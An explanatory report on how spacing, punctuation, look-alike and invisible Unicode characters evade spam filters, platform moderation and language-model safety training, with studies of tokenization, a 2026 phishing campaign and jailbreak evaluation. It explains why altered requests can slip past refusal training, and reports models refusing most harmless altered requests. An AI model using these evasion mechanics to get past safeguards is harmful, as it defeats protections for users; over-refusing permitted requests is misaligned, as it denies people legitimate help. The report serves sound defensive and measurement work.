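# Spacing, punctuation and look-alike characters as a way past text filters and AI safety training

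## How text reaches a filter or a language model, and how its characters can be changed

Text filters are programs that allow or block messages. Email providers use them against spam, social networks against abuse, and AI chatbot companies against requests for dangerous help. People have respelled messages to get past filters for about as long as filters have existed, for example by putting dots between letters, replacing an "o" with a zero, or using a letter from another alphabet. These are character-level changes, which are edits to a text's letters, spaces, case or punctuation that leave its wording recoverable.

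These old tricks are now also used against large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but a model will sometimes answer a request with odd spacing or spelling that it would refuse if it were written normally. The tricks work on both filters and language models partly because both process text as numbers, and two texts that look alike on the screen can be quite different as numbers.

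### From typed characters to stored numbers

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on computers and phones, gives every character a number called a code point. *Code point*, an entry in MDN's web reference, gives the example of capital "A", which is U+0041 (the digits after "U+" are hexadecimal). The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* chapter.

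Unicode assigns code points to characters and leaves their shapes, or glyphs, to the font. Letters from different scripts get different code points even when they look the same, so a computer treats Latin "a" and Cyrillic "a" as different characters, just as it does "a" and "b". Such look-alike characters are also called homoglyphs. Capital and small letters have separate code points too, which the Unicode Consortium acknowledges makes text easier to display but harder to compare. Some code points, called invisible characters, have no visible shape and take up no space on the screen, but are present in the stored text. They tell software where a line may break, for example, or how neighbouring letters should join.

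Unicode includes look-alike and invisible characters on purpose. Russian needs its own "a", and Persian writers use invisible characters to control which letters connect. A filter that rejected every unusual code point would also reject many ordinary messages.

Software turns each code point into bytes to store or transmit it. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and up to four for other characters.

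The simplest filters work directly on this stored text. They have a list of banned words and look for the same code points, in the same order, in each message. This exact matching is a weakness because the filter finds a seven-letter word only if all seven code points appear side by side.

### From stored numbers to tokens

Language models and most modern classifiers need a few more steps. The first, normalisation, is optional and rewrites different encodings or spellings of a text into one standard form. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?" at this step, according to *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, part of a course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Many newer models do much less. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 widely used tokenizers and found that ten apply no Unicode normalisation.

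The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) still describes as the de facto standard. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it from a data compression algorithm. Starting with single characters, the algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this thousands of times. Common words end up as one symbol, while rare words stay split into several.

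Suppose that training has produced these six merges, in this order:

1. i + n → in
2. in + g → ing
3. u + n → un
4. f + un → fun
5. fun + d → fund
6. fund + ing → funding

To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the same order. All six merges apply to the word "funding", which becomes one token. A merge applies only where the exact two symbols in its rule are next to each other, so changing one character in the middle of the word prevents the later merges.

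After tokenization, the model no longer has the letters. It uses each token's number in its vocabulary to look up a list of values, called the token's embedding, and computes with those values. The embedding of "funding" reflects what the model learned about that word in training. If the word is split into pieces such as "fun" and "d", the model looks up different embeddings, and its later layers have to piece the word together from context.

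BPE is deterministic, so a given text always yields the same tokens, and its tokens do not normally extend across a space, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains. However, many tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the word "is" with a space in front of it is token 318, as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows. The same word can therefore have a different number at the start of a line or with a capital, though a person would barely notice the difference. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also notes that tokenization depends heavily on leading spaces, capitals and nearby special characters.

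### One word in four versions

The table shows how the six merges above apply to "funding", first intact and then with each of three changes. The look-alike is a Cyrillic letter in place of the "i". The invisible character, placed after "fun", is a zero-width space, a code point that marks a possible line break.

| Version | What a person sees | What the computer stores | Tokens after the six merges |
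|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | funding | 7 code points, 7 bytes | funding |
| Spaced letters | f u n d i n g | 13 code points, 13 bytes | f, u, n, d, i, n, g |
| One look-alike letter | funding | 7 code points, 8 bytes | fund, Cyrillic letter, n, g |
| One invisible character | funding | 8 code points, 10 bytes | fun, invisible character, d, ing |

A word list that contains "funding" catches the first version and misses the other three. In the last two, a human moderator sees an ordinary word and can't tell by eye why the filter let it through.

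Real tokenizers have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, so their splits will differ from these and from one another. In the spaced version, some would attach each space to the letter after it and others would treat the spaces separately. A vocabulary might contain "ng" or "ding" as a single piece. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes for unfamiliar characters might need two tokens for the Cyrillic letter. Tokenizers differ most in how they handle the invisible character. Of the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues examined, eleven keep such characters as tokens, and one, which works on raw bytes, represents the character as three bytes. The other two remove them or replace them with a standard equivalent. If the invisible character is removed, the fourth version becomes "funding" again.

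The effect of even a doubled space depends on the tokenizer. Hugging Face shows that, given two spaces between "are" and "you", the tokenizers of two Google models, BERT and T5, ignore the extra space, while GPT-2's keeps it as a separate token. So a change that breaks up a word for one model may do nothing to another, and a filter and the model it protects may receive different tokens for the same text.

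Ordinary typing errors have the same effect. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took words that a tokenizer stores whole and added one typo to each. "Development" became three tokens when it lost a letter and four when two letters changed places. In *TokSuite*, "doctor" is one token for the GPT-4o tokenizer, but "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro". Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, splits the same misspelling into "do", "ct" and "ro".

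### The classes of change

Character-level changes fall into seven classes, which differ in what they do to the stored text and in how much a person notices.

| Class | Example | Effect on the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | f u n d i n g; fun ding | Adds, removes or moves spaces and line breaks |
| Punctuation | f.u.n.d.i.n.g | Adds marks inside words, or drops them from sentences |
| Case | fUnDinG | Swaps capital and small letters |
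| Misspelling and scrambling | fundin; fudning | Drops, adds, replaces or reorders letters |
| Symbols for letters | fund1ng | Puts a digit or sign in place of a letter it resembles |
| Look-alike characters | funding, with a Cyrillic letter | Puts a different code point behind the same shape |
| Invisible characters | funding, with a zero-width space | Adds code points that the screen does not show |

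Researchers who test defences use much the same list. *WaveDetect* (2026) presents a detector of machine-written text and tests it on misspellings, look-alikes, swapped capitals, extra spaces, and zero-width spaces on both sides of every visible character. It also tests synonyms and paraphrase, which are not character-level changes because they replace the words themselves. A defence that restores the original spelling does nothing against them.

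The classes overlap slightly. Unicode contains full-width, circled and superscript letters, many of them included for compatibility with older standards. These fall somewhere between symbols and look-alikes, because a reader can see that they are odd but still knows which letter each one stands for. Replacing letters with symbols, known online as leet, ranges from trivial changes to nearly unreadable text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of an online game platform, attributes the usefulness of these substitutions to the gap between human reading and literal string matching.

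Ciphers and encodings replace the original wording, whereas character-level changes leave it on the page, slightly damaged. Base64, a standard way of writing data in plain letters and digits, turns "funding" into "ZnVuZGluZw==". A person needs a decoding tool to read that, and a model needs to have learned the scheme or to work it out. The rest of this report mentions ciphers and encodings only for comparison.

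### Filters, safety training and the end reader

This report covers two kinds of defence. The first is the filter, a rule or classifier that decides whether text may pass and is separate from the model that answers. A list of banned words is a filter, and so is a spam classifier trained on millions of labelled emails. A guard classifier is a filter trained to screen requests to a language model or the model's answers. A filter can have its own cleaning step and tokenizer, and its operator can replace it without changing anything else.

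The second is safety training, in which developers train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, usually by showing it many such requests and rewarding refusals. The same network that interprets a request also produces the refusal. Most of the requests used in this training have ordinary spelling, which is one reason altered text can get past it. An input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks change characters, while others use methods such as role play or long persuasion.

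An evasion works only if the screen fails to recognise the altered text for what it is and the intended reader, whether a person or a model, can still understand it. This limits how much a sender can change, because each further edit made to get past the screen may also make the text harder to understand.

People are the end readers of social media posts and emails. Look-alike and invisible characters don't make the text harder for them to read, and most can read "f u n d i n g" without much trouble.

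In a jailbreak, the end reader is a model. If a guard classifier screens the model's input, the sender needs text that the classifier misreads but the model reads correctly, which can happen when the two differ in size, training or tokenizer. If safety training is the only defence, the same model both screens the request and responds to it. For the jailbreak to work, the model must understand the request well enough to carry it out but fail to treat it as one to refuse. This can happen because understanding requests and refusing them are separately learned behaviours, so refusal can fail on text the model still understands.

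How well do models read altered text, then? Altıntaş and colleagues offer a controlled measurement. They trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, identical except for the tokenizer, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions such as the capital of France, in plain and in altered form. They report the relative loss of accuracy, that is, the drop as a share of the score on the plain questions. Averaged over the 14 models, English text lost:

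- 7 per cent in all lower case, and 14 per cent when capitalised
- 11 per cent with look-alike letters
- 15 per cent with typos
- 64 per cent with spaced letters, and 67 per cent with hyphenated ones

The last pair is close to total failure. The models averaged about 95 per cent on the plain English questions, so a loss of 64 per cent leaves roughly 34 per cent, and guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The order of difficulty for these models is nearly the reverse of what a reader might expect, since spaced letters look like a mild nuisance on the page. The study tested invisible characters only in Persian, where they lowered accuracy by 24 per cent, and in Chinese, where they did not lower it.

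These were small models with little training, though, so their results don't show that models in general cannot read spaced text, or that such text is therefore safe. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models trained on normal tokens can still perform competitively when they receive a text as single characters, and it links this to their reassembling the words internally. The experimenters split the tokens without adding spaces to the text, so the test is not quite the same, but it does suggest that a capable model can recover a word from its letters. A model that reads damaged text better is more useful to people who type badly, but it also satisfies the end-reader condition for a wider range of changes.

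### Counting the errors

A filter can fail by letting harmful text through or by stopping harmless text, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

Harmful messages are rare on most services, so even a small false positive rate can mean that most of the people a filter stops have done nothing wrong. For example, suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter flags 90 of the harmful messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, the true positive rate is 90 per cent and the false positive rate is 2 per cent, but more than two thirds of the 288 flagged messages are harmless.

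Now the senders of the harmful messages start spacing out their letters, and the filter catches only 40 of the 100, so the true positive rate falls to 40 per cent. The false positive rate stays the same because nobody altered the harmless messages. The operator might respond by deleting all spaces before the search, so that the word list catches "f u n d i n g" again. But this would also flag anyone who writes about a "fun dinghy", since those two words contain "funding" once the space is removed. Much of the difficulty in defending against character-level changes is that easy fixes like this one also flag harmless messages.

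The usual measure for a language model is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that get a harmful answer. This differs from the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful messages that get past the filter. Suppose the 100 harmful messages were requests to a chatbot, and the filter misses 60 of them. The model refuses 35 of those, gives useless answers to ten because it misreads them, and gives harmful answers to 15. The filter's miss rate is 60 per cent, and the attack success rate is 15 per cent of requests.

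The attack success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per request. If the senders try each of the 100 requests in ten different spellings, they make 1,000 attempts. If 150 of these succeed, and the successes fall on 40 different requests, the attack success rate is 15 per cent of attempts and 40 per cent of requests.

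## Deciding which changes to guard against: what spammers and social media users do

No filter can undo every change, because each repair also damages some harmless text, as with the "fun dinghy". Its builders have to choose which changes to cover, and the best guide is what evaders actually do. Most of the evidence comes from spammers, who alter words to sell or steal, and from social media users, who alter them to keep posts online, often without breaking any rule. This evidence necessarily leaves out altered messages that nobody noticed.

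### Altered words in email spam

Spam filters of the early 2000s classified messages by the words in them. A spammer could disguise a suspicious word such as "mortgage" by writing "mort gage", which worked until the filter had processed enough spam spelled that way. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) used 606 lines of real spam, containing 849 altered words, to test a program that restores the original spelling. One word could contain several kinds of change, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100 per cent.

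| Change | Share of altered words | Correctly restored |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 50% | 96% |
| Misspelling | 35% | 91% |
| Substituted characters | 21% | 91% |
| Added or removed spaces | 8% | 96% |
| All altered words | 100% | 94% |

The program is a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the sender had ordinary dictionary words in mind and typed them letter by letter, sometimes swapping a letter for a similar character, adding a stray one or leaving a letter out. Given the visible text *o*, it looks for the words *x* that maximise

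P(*x*) × P(*o* | *x*)

The first factor is how common the words are in email, and the second is how likely they are to be written as *o*. For "gre4t pr1ces", the reading "great prices" scores high on both, since the words are common and "4" and "1" look somewhat like "a" and "i". Lee and Ng measured the similarity between characters using their images and sounds, so the program could handle swaps that were not in its 160 lines of training text.

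Hand-written search patterns, a common defence at the time, worked less well. Lee and Ng found that patterns from a generator used with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, missed 6 of 12 sample spellings. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, point out that there are endless ways to respell a word, so a filter that has to learn each one from past spam will lag behind the spammers.

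But the program also got 210 of the 3,956 unaltered words in the test lines wrong, about 5 per cent. It tended to replace words missing from its dictionary with words that were in it, so "dieting" became "editing" and "Panasonic" became "pan sonic". A second version, which allowed for words outside the dictionary, cut these errors to 145 but restored only 92 per cent of the altered words. The program was also slow. It processed 240 characters a second, so a 400-word email would take about ten seconds. Lee, Jeong and Choi later simplified the model in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* by grouping many of its internal states together.

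The counts cover only English spam from one period. The program recognised only 70 basic characters, so the table leaves out look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters. Lee and Ng did not run a spam filter on the restored text, so their results don't show how much more spam a filter would have caught.

### Invisible characters in phishing email

In 2026 a phishing campaign made heavy use of a character that Lee and Ng's program could not have represented. Microsoft found the campaign by accident, according to *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026). Attackers had begun hiding instructions to AI assistants in invisible characters from Unicode's Tags block, a range originally meant for language labels, and Microsoft had written a search rule to find such characters in email. The first version of the rule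 kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After the team excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers.

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Because the senders paused at weekends and 8 February was a Sunday, that day alone is a poor baseline, but Microsoft's counts were also low throughout the week before.

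The messages offered business loans and credit lines, and the senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to hide those words from keyword filters. The messages contained no hidden instructions. About 96 per cent of the matches came from finance-themed sender domains, and Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on the first day.

The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own product. Layers such as sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers flagged over 99 per cent of the messages without having to spot the invisible characters. If that share held on the peak day, these layers missed fewer than 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages. However, Microsoft was reporting on its own defences, and there was no matching set of emails with the words left intact, so we cannot tell how many extra messages got through because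 of the characters. A provider that relies on word lists could have fared much worse.

Most of the mail went out through servers associated with ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. Its spokesperson told Microsoft that the company had tested the technique, that altered messages "receive the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents", and that heavy use of invisible characters counts as a suspicious signal. This is somewhat reassuring about the characters, but the same verdict can also mean that both versions pass, and the campaign sent more than a million messages on many weekdays.

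The campaign began before the senders started using the characters and continued after they largely stopped in mid-May. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*, the security company Fortra had identified the campaign about a year before Microsoft's report.

It is hard for a filter to block every message that shows signs of tampering when the tampering uses ordinary characters. Lee and Ng trained a simple classifier to spot deliberately altered lines, and it was right 70 per cent of the time on a test set split evenly between altered and normal lines. A more elaborate version reached 84 per cent. The classifiers mistook typing errors, emoticons and strange links in ordinary email for evasion. Tags-block characters are a much better signal because, apart from the three flags, they hardly ever occur in normal mail.

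### Posts altered to get past moderators

On social media, both the senders and the alterations are more varied. Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, removes posts on forbidden political subjects, partly by searching for keywords. Its users have long replaced these keywords with homophones, words that sound the same or nearly the same. For example, "river crab" came to stand for "harmonise", slang for censorship, because the two sound alike in Mandarin.

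In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested an automated version of this practice. They took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored, used a program to replace the keywords with homophones, and posted both the original and altered versions from 12 new accounts. They checked every minute, for up to 48 hours, which posts were still visible.

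The altered posts that Weibo removed had lasted 3.94 hours on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the removed originals. But after 48 hours, 337 altered posts and 326 originals remained, and the difference in final censorship was not statistically significant. The comparison of times is also uneven, because Weibo removed 177 altered posts individually but only 31 originals. Another 195 originals disappeared in other ways, apparently because Weibo blocked or froze the accounts that had posted them. Weibo may have treated the posts more leniently than a popular user's post about today's news, because the accounts had no followers and many of the posts were about old events.

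In 1,824 readings of posts containing homophones, native speakers reported difficulty only 52 times, although they guessed all the original keywords in just 30 per cent of the readings. They could evidently follow a post without recovering every word, whereas a program trying to restore the text has to recover them all. However, the experimenters had told them to expect homophones, and a normal reader would have to work that out alone.

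Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that blocking every homophone of 422 keywords would stop nearly 20 million harmless posts a day, about a fifth of Weibo's traffic. Human review would take about 15 extra hours a day for each keyword. Because a program chose the homophones, the experiment cannot show which ones users would pick. It does show that a defence built for English may not work in another language. Unlike a misspelled English word, which usually looks wrong, a Chinese homophone consists of ordinary characters that also appear in innocent posts.

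Respelled tags on Instagram are evidence of which changes people choose for themselves. The platform banned searches for several tags used by communities that promote eating disorders and put warnings on other tags. *Thyghgapp* (2016) examined the respelled tags in 2.5 million posts from these communities, dating from 2011 to 2014. The spelling in its title swaps one vowel and doubles the final letter, so it belongs to the misspelling class. Such a collection can show which spellings people used and how often, but it cannot include posts that Instagram had already deleted or show how many more people a respelled tag reached.

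TikTok users call their coded spellings algospeak. In the summer of 2022, interviewers asked 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada how and why they used it. They found the creators by searching TikTok for videos that contained terms from a list of 70, compiled from news articles and social media. Most of the creators believed that TikTok scanned for keywords, so they mainly altered written text (captions, hashtags and words on the screen). Some thought TikTok also scanned the audio, so they whispered certain words or said code words instead.

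These interviews are better evidence of why creators respell words than of how often they do it. The creators had worked out the moderation rules by trial and error and could not check whether a new spelling had protected a video from moderation. All 19 used algospeak, and the search had excluded videos with graphic violence, crime or extremism, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who respell words to cause harm.

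### The cost of blocking people with lawful subjects

Many of the TikTok creators made videos about sex education, race, mental health or gay and transgender life. One had a video about sexual assault removed for "harassment" after writing that word in it, and found that similar videos stayed up when the word was partly masked. For such users, a filter that recognizes respelled words would bring back the wrongful removals they were trying to avoid.

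In an interview with Diana Yates of the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun argued that TikTok's moderation practices disproportionately affect already marginalised users. A respelled word on a social network is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. An invisible character inside "funding" in an email is much stronger evidence, because few honest senders have a reason to put it there.

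Blocking also changes what people write next. Daniel Klug, who has studied algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that "the platform learns" common respellings and users then move to new codes, images or gestures. Some of these will be harder to undo than the respellings they replaced.

### How human respellings differ from machine-made ones

Many tests of text classifiers use alterations generated by a program (see "Finding where text classifiers fail"). A defence tuned to these may miss the alterations people make. To help address this, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, built a database of more than two million human-written words and spellings, including correctly spelled ones. They drew the first entries from public collections made for research on rumours, hate speech and cyberbullying, and kept adding new ones from Twitter.

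The system groups words by sound, giving each a code based on its consonants. It treats look-alike characters as the same and keeps the opening letters fixed. For example, "dirty" and "dirrrty" share a code. To find respellings of a word, the system takes every spelling with the same code that is within a set number of single-character edits, three by default. To restore a sentence, it searches from each respelling back to possible original words and uses a language model to choose the one that best fits the context.

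Le and colleagues found that programs and people alter words quite differently. Programs tend to swap neighbouring letters ("demorcats"), hit a nearby key or add an accent. People repeat letters, put hyphens inside words ("vac-cine"), spell by sound, and use capitals to add an opinion, as in "repubLIEcans". That last spelling would get past some filters, but its writer may only have wanted to insult a party. In searches of Twitter from November 2021, 46 per cent of the tweets found with "vaccine" were negative in tone, compared with 61 per cent when the search included respellings.

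Human respellings still cause errors in filters. When Le and colleagues used them to alter a quarter of the words in their test texts, the accuracy of Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments, fell by nearly 10 per cent. However, a program inserted those spellings at a fixed rate, and real posts may contain far fewer. The comparison between people and programs gives examples but no frequencies, so a designer cannot use it to work out which habit is the most common. The database matches words that sound the same, so it will not find code words.

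### Respelling a word and replacing it

Character repair, which uses a program to restore the usual spelling, can turn "auti$m" back into "autism", but it can't decode "clock app", which TikTok users write to mean "TikTok". The defender needs to know what the phrase means in that community, and even then it can be ambiguous, because some people use it to mean an app that shows the time.

Repair could undo only some algospeak. Of the 70 terms on the TikTok interviewers' list, 13 replace a letter with a digit or sign, which is the easiest kind of change to undo, and 21 contain an emoji. The other 36 are abbreviations, sound-based spellings and code words, and repair would help with only some of them. These are counts of different terms, not of how often people use them.

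*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) measures how much each kind of change hinders detection and understanding. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered the most telling words in each, one after another, using seven strategies from a taxonomy based on that same list. Seven language models then judged whether each sentence was misinformation and, separately, tried to recover the original words. The table gives the results for one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with fractions taken from fitted curves.

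| Change | Altered words before it misses half the sentences | Altered words before it fails to recover half the words |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling as a non-word | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling by sound | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Respelling helped the sender little here, because the model could usually still read the word and still recognised the misinformation. Code words hid the message much better, but the model could rarely work out what they stood for. The paraphrase row understates how well paraphrasing works for the sender, because the test required almost the exact original wording, while a reader needs only the meaning.

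The experiment is small and artificial. One person altered the sentences, language models stood in for human readers, and the detector was a prompted chatbot model, although a large platform might use something cheaper. Fillies and colleagues note that the balance also depends on shared context. A community that has used a code word for months will understand it at once, while a newcomer or a model has to interpret it without explanation. Even so, the results suggest that a platform that filters with a capable language model has less to gain from repairing misspellings than one that uses a word list, and more to gain from tracking new code words.

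### Choosing the changes to cover

A team that is planning a defence should first write down who has to understand the altered text, in which languages, and through which channels it arrives. Each answer removes some changes from the list or adds others:

- **End readers.** Spammers and social media users write for people, so their habits show only which changes people can read. If the end reader is a language model, the team has to test what that model can read.
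- **Languages.** A Chinese service needs to consider homophones, and a Persian one has to let through the invisible characters of normal writing.
- **Channels.** A hashtag ends at the first space, so spaced letters are of little use there. Words on the screen of a video are part of the picture, and a text filter will not see them until another program has read them off.

Next the team needs a sample of harmful messages that does not come from the filter it wants to improve, because that filter catches only the changes it already handles. User reports, accounts flagged for their behaviour and random samples read by people are better sources. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and read the text from the image. A mismatch between that text and the stored text would point to a hidden change, whatever character the sender had used.

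The team can then estimate, for each change, how many harmful messages get past the filter and still make sense to their readers. This is the number of messages with the change, multiplied by the share the filter misses and the share of readers who understand it. Suppose a sample of harmful messages gives these results:

| Change | Messages | Filter misses | Readers understand | Missed and understood |
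|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation inside words | 600 | 10% | 90% | 54 |
| Misspelling | 300 | 20% | 95% | 57 |
| Look-alike characters | 80 | 90% | 100% | 72 |
| Code words | 100 | 95% | 40% | 38 |

Look-alike characters do the most damage, but they are the rarest change in this sample, so ranking by frequency alone would put them last. Character repair would not catch any of the 38 code words, which need a different defence, such as moderators who know the community.

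The team should weight the last column by harm, so that a threat of violence counts for more than an advertisement. It should also count how many harmless messages contain each change. On a social network where thousands of people respell the names of illnesses, restoring the usual spelling and then judging the whole post will do less harm than blocking every respelled word.

Past frequency is a poor guide to the future use of changes that have no drawback for the sender. Heavy misspelling puts readers off, which limits its use, but an invisible character can go into millions of emails without any recipient noticing. On 8 February 2026, a ranking based on Microsoft's counts would have placed Tags-block characters near the bottom. A day later, they were in more than a million messages. It makes sense to guard against such changes before they become common, provided that the repair preserves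 legitimate uses such as the three flags, and to decide on other changes by repeating the count regularly.

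## Measuring whether a defence works

Once a team has chosen the changes to guard against, it has to find out whether its defence copes with them. The obvious test is to alter some harmful messages, send them in and count how many get through. But a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score, so the team also has to send in harmless texts with the same alterations. A full test has six steps:

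1. Fix the texts. Choose harmful and harmless texts on matching subjects before seeing any results, and set some aside that nobody uses to tune the defence.
2. Apply each change at stated strengths, such as look-alikes in one word out of ten, in half the words and in all of them. Save the altered texts, so that every version of the defence faces the same ones.
3. Check that the end reader can still read the result, for example by asking a model to restate it in normal spelling.
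4. Run the harmful and the harmless texts through the same change, and send in both sets unaltered as well.
5. Judge the answers, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.
6. Report both error rates for each change and strength, along with the number of tries per request.

The team should also write down what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests the sample represents, and what the attacker may do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the rates being compared differ on these points. For example, researchers compare a success rate from one try per request with a rate that counts the best of many tries, which the paper likens to comparing one drug's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate.

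### Harmless requests with the same alterations

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured how much a test misses when it leaves out harmless texts. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set, JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless requests on the same themes. They sent each request to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, once in normal spelling and once with look-alike letters. They put the altered requests in a template, a short introduction saying that the text was encoded, because attack benchmarks usually add one. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

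The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on the matched harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a gap of +1, and a model that refuses both equally often has a gap of 0. The table gives refusals per 100 requests.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harm gap, plain | Harmful, look-alikes | Harmless, look-alikes | Harm gap, look-alikes |
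|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | +0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | +0.81 | 91 | 30 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | +0.79 | 93 | 48 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | +0.37 | 91 | 63 | +0.28 |

The four models' refusal rates on plain harmful requests ranged from 38 per cent for Mistral to 95 per cent for Tülu, a spread of 57 percentage points. With look-alike characters, the spread was only 8 points. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, four identical models typically differed by about 4 points through chance alone, so some of the 8-point spread is probably real, but it is too small to rank the models by. On harmless requests, the spread grew from 15 points to 69 with look-alikes.

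Llama refused 99 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless requests, so a test with only harmful requests would have ranked it first. Qwen refused slightly fewer of the harmful requests but answered 70 of the 100 harmless ones. Some operators may be happy to refuse all text with look-alikes, since few honest users send it, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on that. But operators need to test with harmless requests to find out whether a model does this.

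The same goes for filters. Their equivalent of the harm gap is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, both measured on altered text. A filter's false positive rate can be far higher on altered text than on normal spelling, but few researchers check this. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, and only one reported how often models rejected harmless text after the same transformation.

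### The effect of the template

The altered requests differed from the plain ones in both the letters and the template. To separate the effects of the two, Zhang and colleagues also put the template around normally spelled text. The table shows the harm gap in each condition. Its figures come from a separate run, so some differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain | Template, normal letters | Template, look-alikes |
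|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

With no letters changed, the template's announcement raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 83 per cent and removed most of its harm gap. With Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and changing the letters caused the loss.

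Even a program that restored normal letters perfectly would leave the template in place, so on these figures it would bring Llama's gap back only to +0.16. A tester without the extra control might conclude that the program had failed. Ordinary users who paste in a few odd characters don't announce an encoding, so the look-alike figures for Llama probably overstate how often it would refuse them.

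### Text that the model cannot read

A model that can't read a request will not give a harmful answer to it, and a careless tester would count this as safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each model to decode and restate the altered texts. All four models could usually read the look-alikes, scoring 88 to 98 per cent. They read the harmful and harmless texts about equally well, so differences in reading do not explain the harm gaps.

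A second encoding used the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. Three of the models could read it perfectly, but Mistral could not read it at all and refused all 200 requests. A test with only the harmful requests would have given Mistral a perfect safety score.

Models also sometimes just repeat the altered text. The judge's instructions were to count these echoes as refusals, and it did so for all 1,500 that Zhang and colleagues tested. They recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected any result where the gap changed by more than its margin of error. The results for full-width letters and zero-width characters failed this check on three of the four models.

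Look-alikes passed, but the judge seems to have counted many replies as refusals that weren't. Two models from other companies rechecked a sample of 200 verdicts and estimated that 63 and 49 per cent of the judge's refusals were echoes or irrelevant replies. These replies were harmless, but they don't show that the model recognised a harmful request.

Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults they found in their own and others' methods, and six of them make models look safer than they are. Such faults are easy to overlook because nobody has a reason to search for a bug when every attack fails.

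### Results that differ by encoding and by training stage

With the mathematical letters, Llama's harm gap was +0.18 instead of 0.00. Its refusals fell from 99 to 59 per cent on the harmful requests and from 99 to 41 per cent on the harmless ones. Qwen's gap was +0.77, compared with +0.59 for look-alikes in the same run, while Tülu's was slightly smaller than with look-alikes. Whether the harm gap disappears therefore depends on the combination of model and encoding, so a team cannot assume that a result for one encoding will hold for another. The study does not establish why refusals stop depending on whether a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues looked for an answer inside the models but withdrew the result after finding that their probe had learned to recognise individual requests.

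They also tested Tülu after three successive stages of its training, which its developers have published. Between the first stage and the last, the refusal rate for harmful requests written in look-alike characters fell from 99 to 94 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The rate for harmless ones fell from 79 to 48 per cent, so the harm gap rose from +0.20 to +0.46. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this improvement or even shown a slight decline. The gap on plain text rose by about as much, from +0.55 to +0.80, so the model improved on altered text but remained about as far behind its performance on plain text.

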